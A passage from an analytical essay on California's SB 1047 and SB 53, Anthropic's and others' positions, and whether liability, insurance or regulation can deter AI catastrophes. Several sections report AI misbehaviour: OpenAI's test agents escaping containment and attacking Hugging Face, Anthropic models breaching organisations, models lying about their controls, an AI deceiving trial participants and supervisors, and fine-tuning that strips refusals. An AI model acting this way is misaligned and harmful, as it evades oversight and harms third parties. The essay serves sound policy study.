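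Within about a year, Wiener went from proposing audits from 2026 in SB 1047, to proposing them from 2030, to dropping them entirely. This cut is the hardest to reconcile with the working group's report, which stressed independent evaluation. A large developer must still describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it chooses them and decides what they examine. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). That suggests he saw Newsom as an obstacle, though he may only have expected the politics to change.

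The revenue threshold also went against the group's advice. The group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a very influential model. Business lobbies quoted this passage to argue that SB 53 ignored dangerous models from small companies. They had a point, although covering those companies would have brought SB 53 closer to the kind of law that they and others had said would crush startups.

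Newsom's position is harder to explain. SB 53 focuses on large models and applies regardless of where they are used, both features he had criticised when he vetoed SB 1047. It also adds a test of the company's wealth. He may have cared less about which models a law covered when it required so little of their developers.

### What SB 53 requires

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million the year before.

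A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the successor to SB 1047's safety and security protocol. In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what protections it uses, how it guards unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The law sets no standard for how good any of this has to be. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

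SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. SB 1047 had set the threshold for damage at $500 million.

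When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outsiders were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must normally explain why. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, every three months unless it proposes another reasonable schedule.

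All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Late amendments greatly narrowed the reporting requirement. Theft of a model's weights now counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer may not have to report that a foreign government has copied its best model unless someone is hurt or killed. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft itself.

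The law is more ambitious about deception. If a model lies during routine testing about how well the controls on it are working, and the lie materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, the developer must report it even if nobody has been harmed. Senator Scott Wiener's office, which gave this example, called the requirement the first of its kind in the world.

SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law does not protect an engineer on an unrelated product who sees and reports the same problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on how they are handling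 the complaint. The National Law Review notes that whistleblowers who win in court can recover their lawyers' fees.

A large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false statement about its safety work. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

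SB 53 also kept CalCompute, the public computing cluster. A consortium of 14 members, including labour representatives and academics, is to design it and report by January 2027, if the legislature provides the money.

Under SB 53, a startup with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 2×10^26 operations must publish a short report giving details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical incidents and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. But it does not need a framework or have to disclose whether it has tested the model for danger. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so the state could not use it to fine the startup for failing to report an incident.

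### How closely the law matches what Anthropic had asked for

The table sets SB 53 beside the final SB 1047 and Anthropic's requests of July 2024.

| | SB 1047, final version | Anthropic's requests, July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or costly fine-tunes | Developers of models costing over $100 million | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
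| Safety plan | Developer writes it; must take reasonable care | Developer decides what it contains | Developer decides, but must cover listed topics |
| Enforcement before harm | Injunctions for any violation; fines on developers in an imminent threat | Only for a missing plan, a breach of it, lies about it, or imminent catastrophe | Fines for missing documents, breaches of the plan, false statements and unreported incidents |
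| After a catastrophe | Damages and large fines if the developer was careless | Liability if a poor plan contributed | No new liability |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not mentioned | None |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | Abolish the proposed agency | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors; dangers as well as breaches | Direct employees; only lies about the plan or failure to follow it | Employees who handle safety risks; dangers as well as breaches |
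| Customer checks by cloud companies | Required | Delete | None |

On most points, SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's requests than SB 1047 was. The state can punish a large developer before any harm occurs, for roughly the failures Anthropic had listed, and the ordinary deadline for incident reports is the one Anthropic proposed. Wiener accepted Anthropic's view of which whistleblowers should be protected but kept his own broader view of what they could report.

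The row on catastrophes is the big exception. SB 53 lets companies choose their own precautions, as Anthropic's deterrence model did, but leaves out the liability that was meant to make them choose well. Someone harmed by a model could still sue under ordinary negligence law, but the bill doesn't clarify how that law applies to AI. SB 53 therefore comes close to the transparency-only arrangement that Anthropic warned Newsom about in August 2024, though it adds fines for companies that don't follow their own plans, however weak those plans are.

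### Why Anthropic endorsed it

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last round of cuts, and was the first large AI company to do so. It still preferred a federal law but said that AI would not "wait for consensus in Washington". The company thought the bill carried out the working group's "trust but verify" approach through disclosure, without the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

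Dario Amodei gave KQED a similar explanation. He said Anthropic had seen "a good idea at the heart" of SB 1047 but worried that companies would have to comply with precise tests that would soon be outdated. That criticism fits the July 2024 text better than the amended one. Amodei also liked the exemption for smaller companies, because Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

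Anthropic's main argument for SB 53 was about competitive pressure, which supporters of SB 1047 had also cited the year before. The company and several competitors already published their safety policies and detailed reports on their models, but it argued that more powerful models could give companies "growing incentives to dial back" such work. The argument is sound for disclosure but weaker for the precautions themselves, because a company under competitive pressure can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason.

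Anthropic also named three gaps in the bill. It said that the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes. Wiener's recent amendments had widened the second and third gaps by simplifying what companies had to disclose and removing the Attorney General's power to update who was covered. Anthropic had objected to the Frontier Model Division in 2024, so its wish for regulators with more power was a shift, although it had said then that firmer rules might make sense later.

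Anthropic's list included neither the missing liability nor the audits. The company may have thought that asking for either would endanger a bill with only days left to pass, or it may have come to value disclosure for its own sake. Either way, its endorsement shows that it would accept a law without the incentive it had put at the centre of its 2024 proposal.

Wiener was delighted. He said it could be hard to tell where many AI companies would come down on safety, and added, "Never Anthropic." In the summer of 2024, however, some people had found it hard to tell whether Anthropic would support SB 1047.

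### Who else moved

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, a policy group, replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which the Assembly committee did not list as a supporter or an opponent of SB 53. The sponsors gave up the most, because they had wanted an enforceable duty of reasonable care and settled for a duty to explain. Wiener's office again presented the bill as a way to make companies' voluntary commitments binding.

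Several groups that had thought SB 1047 too weak backed SB 53, even though it was weaker. The committee's list of supporters includes the Future of Life Institute, the Transparency Coalition and the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Stuart Russell urged Newsom to sign the bill, but complained that AI companies still faced "fewer legal requirements" than sandwich shops. PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are not listed as supporters or opponents. All the registered opponents were business groups, so no safety organisation formally opposed SB 53 for being too weak.

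The supporters who did find SB 53 lacking said so mildly. Amodei told KQED that the bill could go further, and the strongest sentence in Anthropic's list of gaps was "there's always a risk that some powerful models may not be covered". The Assembly committee, which was friendly to the bill, was blunter, calling the penalties "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so supporters had good reason to keep their disappointment with SB 53 to themselves until he signed it.

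Dean Ball hardly needed to change his position, because Wiener had moved closer to it. SB 53 includes two of the three measures Ball had suggested passing separately, whistleblower protection and transparency, and drops the duty of care he had found too vague. It still combines several measures in one bill and still selects models by training computation, so Ball could have accepted its contents while continuing to object to how it selects models.

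SB 53 also left out much of what defenders of open-weight models had objected to. It has no shutdown requirement and does not make the original developer liable when someone else modifies a model and causes a disaster. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for his amendments and took the position "oppose unless amended", a slight softening for the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047. They still wanted the bill to state that a developer's duties end once someone else has substantially modified the model. They also asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before any fine and said that $1 million was too much for a paperwork error. The Chamber of Progress stayed opposed.

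OpenAI's position changed later and more than anyone else's. It is on neither of the committee's lists, and in 2025 it had asked Newsom to favour national consistency. Politico, in a report linked by KQED, mentioned apparent input from OpenAI and others in the September amendments. If so, the company helped shape a bill it did not endorse. The bill did accommodate companies that wanted one national standard by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule in place of parts of SB 53, provided the federal rule is at least as strict.

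In August 2026, OpenAI publicly backed SB 53 and asked California to strengthen it, as Engadget reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for signs that they might break through another organisation's security. It also wanted stronger protections against models that get around a company's internal controls. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's own models had done what it wanted the law to guard against. Both proposals would require particular precautions before anyone is hurt, the kind of duty OpenAI had objected to a state imposing in 2024. It now suggested that state laws could become the basis of a national standard.

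### The first year in force

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and how the company would respond to an incident. Anthropic had told legislators that SB 53 would formalise practices it already followed, so complying should have been easier for it than for a company without them.

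The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, which it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI had apparently released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework, which is punishable by a fine under SB 53.

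OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). The report also advertised the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks" involving research and tool use. A user can step in at any point during a long task, so it is not necessarily autonomous, but long tasks and autonomous ones are similar enough that the Midas Project's reading was reasonable.

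The dispute exposed a weakness in making companies follow rules they write themselves. A company can comply more easily with an ambiguous framework than a precise one, and it can clarify an awkward sentence the same week it releases a model. Still, without SB 53, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise, and OpenAI might not have felt it had to explain the sentence.

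A far more serious case followed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Hundreds of them escaped the testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, for about two and a half days. Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, opened a formal investigation, issued a subpoena and then sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

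Bonta built his case on older laws. His two claims are that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. (The court could count violations in other ways, for example by the number of misleading statements, and reach a much larger sum.)

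SB 53 may be a poor fit for the attack. Nobody died, and no one has put the damage near $1 billion, so the attack would probably count as a critical safety incident only under the clause on deceptive models, and only if the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The older laws also let Bonta seek any profits from the alleged misconduct and an order forcing OpenAI to change its practices, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) explains. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek such orders.

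OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office said it still did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. That is discouraging almost eleven months into a transparency law, though state officials may have learned more than the public can see from the confidential summaries that OpenAI owed the Office of Emergency Services. That office's first yearly incident report, which will omit companies' names, is not due until January 2027.

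The Transparency Coalition's leaders worried in 2024 that a weak law would satisfy legislators and delay a stronger one. So far SB 53 has not had that effect. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that by early October 2026 Newsom had signed two more bills to strengthen AI safeguards and had ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. But the attack on Hugging Face probably did more than SB 53 to bring legislators back to the subject, so SB 53 could still delay a stronger law in a year without such an incident.

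## Whether liability after a disaster can replace enforcement before it

SB 53 contains neither the liability that Anthropic proposed in 2024 nor the duty of care that Tegmark and others wanted the state to enforce before anyone was hurt. It therefore did not settle their disagreement. Anthropic expected companies to be careful if they would have to pay for a catastrophe. Its critics thought compensation would come too late to help and might be more than anyone could pay.

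### How liability makes a company careful

Under negligence law, people and companies can have to pay compensation if they injure someone or damage property by failing to take reasonable care. This already applies to AI developers, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explained in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). They imagined researchers asking a model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners could sue the developer for failing to contain the worm.

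The law is less clear when a criminal misuses a model. Courts usually excuse a defendant who could not have foreseen the misuse, and AI companies would struggle to claim that after years of warning the public about misuse. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for misuse they could foresee, and each state could treat AI developers differently. SB 1047 would have made the duty explicit in California. Anthropic, and later Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), therefore described the bill as largely a clarification of existing law.

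Economists treat the company's decision as a trade-off between the cost of precautions and the expected loss from an accident. Let *x* be what the company spends on precautions, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that spending, and *L* the loss if one happens. Society is best off when the company chooses the *x* that minimizes *x + p(x)L*, because any further spending would exceed the expected damage it prevented. A company that has to pay *L* after every accident would choose the same *x* out of self-interest. The idea attracted Anthropic because nobody has to tell the company which precautions to take.

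### When the damage is more than the company can pay

The argument fails if the company can't pay *L*. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gave the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will act as if an accident could cost only $30,000, and will take too little care.

A commenter on LessWrong applied this reasoning to Anthropic's July letter. If a developer has $5 billion and its model causes $1 billion in damage, the developer can pay all of it and has the right incentive to prevent it. But if the model contributes to a $400 billion catastrophe, the developer can lose at most $5 billion, or 1.25 percent of the damage, and other people bear the rest.

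To see how this changes the choice of precautions, suppose the developer can halve the chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. (These probabilities are only for illustration.)

| | $1 billion disaster | $400 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage the precaution prevents | $5 million | $2 billion |
| Expected payment it saves the company, if liable for every disaster | $5 million | $25 million |
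| Expected payment it saves the company, if liable only when careless | $10 million | $50 million |

For the larger disaster, a $100 million precaution would be worth $2 billion to society, but the company would lose money on it under either rule.

The last row is higher because a careful company owes nothing under negligence law. Under strict liability, a company pays however careful it was, so the precaution only halves its chance of having to pay, whereas under negligence the precaution removes that chance and saves the company the full $50 million it would otherwise expect to lose. For the $1 billion disaster, this saving is more than the precaution is worth, but a court should not call a company careless for skipping a precaution that cost more than the harm it prevented. Shavell showed that defendants' inability to pay is therefore a smaller problem under negligence. SB 1047 and Anthropic's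 proposal both used reasonable care, so the commenter's figures somewhat overstate the weakness of liability. But $50 million is still far less than $2 billion, and the company has to know in advance what a court will consider careful.

A penalty for skipping the precaution avoids much of this difficulty. If the company expects the state to notice, the penalty only has to exceed the precaution's $100 million cost, and a company with $5 billion can pay that. The commenter compared this to penalties for nuclear plant operators, who can face them for unsafe practices that never lead to an accident.

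In the example, the fines in the July version of SB 1047 were too small to make the developer take the precaution. They were capped at $45 million for a developer that had spent $150 million on computing power. A court order would have worked however much the precaution cost, and the final August version allowed courts to issue such orders before any harm occurred. On these numbers, the final bill could have achieved more than the stricter-looking July text, if the state found out about the missing precaution and persuaded a judge that it was necessary. Brookings overlooked these orders when it reported that the amended bill let the Attorney General sue only over actual or imminent critical harm.

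### Whether the leading companies are really too poor

The commenter's developer is small by current standards. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which companies could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one business. He had no doubt that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, but thought many start-ups would probably go bankrupt. In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic had little cash to spare but might be able to raise it if their investors did not panic.

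Trout used figures from the first half of 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. By March 2026 they valued it at $852 billion, according to Reuters. Victims could not collect that sum, because it mostly reflects hopes of future profit and would shrink quickly after a disaster. But the owners would still lose it, and the fear of that loss makes them careful. Liability should therefore deter today's leading companies better than the $5 billion example suggests, and be weakest against a small newcomer with a dangerous model. However, a company that can survive a $20 billion judgment may still be unable to pay for a $400 billion catastrophe.

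Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, was surprised to conclude that inability to pay damages was not the industry's main problem. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if each had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because both believe they are in a race whose winner may decide humanity's future. Competition makes companies fix frequent faults, such as chatbots inventing facts, because customers notice them, but it does little to prevent rare disasters, which a customer choosing between two products will probably never see.

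If executives discount a possible lawsuit because they think winning the race matters more, liability will not deter them enough, even at a company that could pay. This is a more serious problem for Anthropic's proposal than bankruptcy. A rule that every competitor must follow before releasing a model does not depend on how executives weigh a distant lawsuit, although the state still has to enforce it.

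### Making companies pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks courts can fix the problem without a regulator. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposed that when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the company should also pay for the catastrophe it risked.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. A company with $5 billion could pay these damages, but could not have paid $1 trillion after a catastrophe.

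Anthropic's plan had no such mechanism, since it tied the quality of a company's safety plan to liability for an actual catastrophe. Weil's proposal would make the company pay while it still can. It would also give jurors an advantage over regulators, who have to estimate the danger before the system fails, because jurors would know how it had failed.

Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the actual harm. The award in Weil's example is 200 times larger. Trout (2024) warned in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that an award that large might violate the constitutional right to due process. He also doubted that companies would learn much from such an indirect signal. Weil answered the legal doubts by saying that state courts or legislatures could change the rules on punitive damages. He preferred legislation because judges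 would take too long.

Weil's method also depends on near misses happening and coming to light before a catastrophe. If the first serious failure is the catastrophic one, any lawsuit will come too late. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he conceded that companies might learn to prevent the small harms that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large risk. He wanted courts to set damages according to how closely the small harm and the large risk were connected, but juries would then have to estimate a connection that safety researchers cannot yet measure well.

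### Whether insurers could do the checking

Insurance, which Anthropic had mentioned in its August letter, could make a company pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Weil suggested requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous. Under this proposal, a developer could deploy a model only if it convinced an insurer that the model was safe enough or raised the money to cover the risk itself.

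Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can tell a careful company from a careless one. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solution to the Judgment-Proof Problem*, found that it tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful the policyholder is, and to weaken care when they can't. A developer saves little by testing its models properly if its premium is the same either way and the insurer pays for the accident.

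Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect this because of how insurance against hacking turned out. In 2012, American officials hoped insurers would discover which security measures worked and reward customers for adopting them. Instead, insurers sent out questionnaires, on which a company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly. Most insurers set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry, so better security did not make a policy cheaper. Insurers also did not foresee the jump in 2019 and 2020 in claims for ransomware, in which hackers lock a victim's files and demand payment.

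The risk of an AI catastrophe is harder for insurers to price than the risk of hacking, because there are few past cases, models change quickly, and a fault in one popular model could affect many of an insurer's customers at once. Insurers also have a reason not to examine customers too closely, because they want to keep them. Schwarcz, an insurance law scholar, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, concluded that only rules imposed before harm occurs were likely to significantly change how AI companies test and protect their models.

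Their history may be too pessimistic. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits worried insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, a standard precaution. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that some insurers required it, but note that a customer might forget to switch it on for old accounts. Insurers can apparently spread a simple precaution that is easy to check, but this doesn't show that they could judge whether a new model would help someone build a biological weapon.

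Trout thinks a specialist could. He wants the law to require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would have a reason to monitor the others, since it would help pay for their mistakes. He would not let a company satisfy the rule by insuring only with its own subsidiary. For disasters too large for any private insurer, he has suggested that the government insure the companies and charge riskier ones more.

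In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout followed the example of nuclear power and proposed that developers alone be liable for catastrophes, whether or not they had been careless, but only up to a cap that would keep the risk insurable. Weil rejected the nuclear model for AI. He argued that rules can deal with the danger above the cap for reactors because engineers know how to run them safely, but that nobody knows how to run an arbitrarily powerful AI system safely. He wanted developers to bear the whole risk.

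None of these schemes would arise without legislation. Ordinary business policies already exclude losses from war, nuclear accidents and failures of critical infrastructure, and insurers have been withdrawing from AI more generally. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state commissioners had approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurance also can't replace liability, because a company that doesn't expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to insure against it. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) made this point to the experts whose work shaped SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI published those comments as their writers' views, not its own.

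### What regulators and courts would get wrong

Anthropic warned in 2024 that the state might "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe, and that warning still holds. Weil similarly argues that regulators know less about advanced models than the companies that build them, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. Regulators are good at making companies adopt proven precautions, but AI safety has few of those. He believes that a company expecting to pay for its risks would look for new precautions.

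That advantage belongs mainly to strict liability. Under negligence, a company that follows established good practice is usually safe from a lawsuit and gains little by inventing something better. Weil's and Shavell's arguments therefore favor different rules, because strict liability does more to encourage research, while negligence works better when companies can't pay damages. By choosing negligence, Anthropic may have given up some of the experimentation it hoped for.

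A LessWrong user who reviewed Anthropic's July letter thought that industry was less likely to gain influence over judges than over a state agency, but that courts would almost certainly have no experts on AI. Courts can, however, hear expert witnesses, as they do in medical cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted that a final judgment can take years or even decades, and that most claims settle before they can create a precedent. They wanted liability to support regulation, and would have chosen regulation over liability if they could have only one.

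One of them, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, has since raised a more troubling objection in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits over advanced AI, but argues that the fear of being sued discourages developers from investigating new dangers and telling anyone about them. If a company runs a test and finds that its model can help design a pathogen, the result may later be used as evidence against it, a risk the company can avoid by not running the test.

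The temptation for developers to stay ignorant of risks complicates Anthropic's proposal, which relied on developers because they know their own technology best. A court might treat a failure to test as careless, which would reduce that temptation. But if nobody else has thought of a danger, there may be no accepted test that the developer should have run. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts urgently need the power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks.

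Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that regulators also don't know which safeguards to require. They praised SB 53 for starting with reports, which would at least produce the data that regulators and insurers both lack. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it supports mandatory safeguards only after there are reports to learn from.

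### Anthropic's change to its own safety policy

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

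People who favour flexible plans can see this as the revision Anthropic had always said would be necessary. The company wrote its first policy in 2023 with no experience of applying one. A pause by one company might only let a less careful competitor take the lead, and a law that held Anthropic to that policy could have made the outcome worse.

Critics can reply that a promise to stop matters most when it is hard to keep, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition made it harder to keep. Supporters of SB 1047 had predicted that voluntary commitments in general would fail this way. Their argument is stronger on one point. Anthropic argued for flexibility in 2024 on the grounds that companies would learn which precautions worked, but the new exception depends on what competitors are doing, not on having learned that the old safeguards were unnecessary.

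SB 1047 would have addressed part of Anthropic's worry by barring every covered developer, whoever was ahead, from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would not have stopped them from continuing to develop such a model, so the ban was narrower than the pledge Anthropic gave up.

Under Anthropic's deterrence model, the change would have mattered only after a catastrophe, when a court could compare the weakened plan with the best practice of the time. If all the leading companies had dropped similar pledges, the comparison might not count against any of them. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American courts ask what is reasonable, not merely what is common, so a whole industry can be careless. Even then, companies would learn which of their shared habits a court considered careless only after a catastrophe.

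### The 2026 break-ins and the $500 million line

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. None of these incidents appears to have come close to a critical harm under SB 1047, and nobody has publicly estimated the damage at near $500 million.

The liability that Anthropic proposed in 2024 would therefore not have applied. The state could have acted only if a company had broken or misrepresented its own safety plan, or if a catastrophe was imminent. The final SB 1047 allowed fines for lesser harms too, so the Attorney General might have sought a fine if carelessness that violated the bill had led to the damage. He could also have asked a court to order better containment without waiting for another break-in.

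Ordinary negligence law has no $500 million threshold either. The attack on Hugging Face closely resembles the escaped worm that van der Merwe and colleagues imagined two years earlier, and a victim could sue over even a small loss. But having to compensate someone for a small loss does little to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The incidents are more encouraging for Weil's proposal because they show that AI systems can fail visibly and with limited harm before they cause a catastrophe, as his punitive damages require. A court would still have to decide how much worse the break-ins could have been. If it found even a 0.1 percent chance of a $400 billion catastrophe, the damages would be $400 million, enough to matter to a large company. Existing law gives courts little basis for such an award, and SB 53 did not add any.

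### The return of outside checks

Wiener had removed independent audits from SB 53, but outside checks returned to state policy in 2026 with Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. These checks matter to both sides of the argument over liability. An Attorney General has to know about a dangerous practice to seek an order against it, an insurer has to examine a company's testing to reward it for good work, and a court judging a disaster needs records of what the company did beforehand.

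In 2024 Anthropic worried that the state would use audits to prescribe precautions indirectly, yet it also named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable. An auditor can check whether a company's tests make sense without requiring every company to run the same ones. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has the same reason as a cyber insurer to avoid examining the company closely.

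## Whether SB 1047 would have stopped open-weight releases

If an auditor finds a fault in a closed model, the developer can fix it for every user, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't fix the copies other people have downloaded. This made open-weight models hard for any law on catastrophic risk to deal with. But publishing weights lets people outside the largest companies study advanced models and find their faults, so someone who feared dangerous AI could reasonably want either more open releases or fewer.

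Accountable AI's newsletter essay *SB 1047* supports both open models and the bill. It argues that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies and help safety by widening the base of developers, and that banning them would not keep criminals from getting them. Critics thought Wiener's bill might end open releases of the most advanced models without formally banning anything.

### How a developer could answer for someone else's version

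Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, the AI researcher Howard (2024) described a case where the restrictions were political. The Chinese model Qwen 2 72B repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan and denied that there were detention camps in Xinjiang. After another group fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, it called Taiwan a sovereign state and described the camps in detail. Howard pointed out that Western readers would welcome this change but the Chinese Communist Party would not.

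The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 bill analysis, *SB 1047*, also compared the amounts of data used in training and fine-tuning. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million in the original training. Yet the bill left the original developer responsible for fine-tuned versions until someone had fine-tuned the model with almost a third of the computing power used to train the smallest covered model. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning.

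The final text required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer could not publish the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would do so. It also had to take reasonable care, as far as possible, to ensure that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative, which is difficult when anyone who downloads the model can remove identifying marks. The developer could not use its licence to shift liability to users in exchange for access, because the bill voided such contracts.

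Meta had the most to lose from these rules. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1 405B, by far the most powerful open-weight model released up to that point, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI. Meta had used 3.8×10^25 operations to train it, and the bill's threshold was 10^26. A successor trained with about 2.6 times as much computation would have crossed the threshold, and Lee found it easy to imagine Meta's next generation doing so.

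Suppose Meta spends $150 million training a successor to Llama 3.1 405B with 2×10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A criminal group then removes the model's refusals for about $45,000, using the same share of the original training that changed Qwen. Under SB 1047, Meta would still be responsible for the modified model. Responsibility would pass to the group only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations, almost four fifths of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

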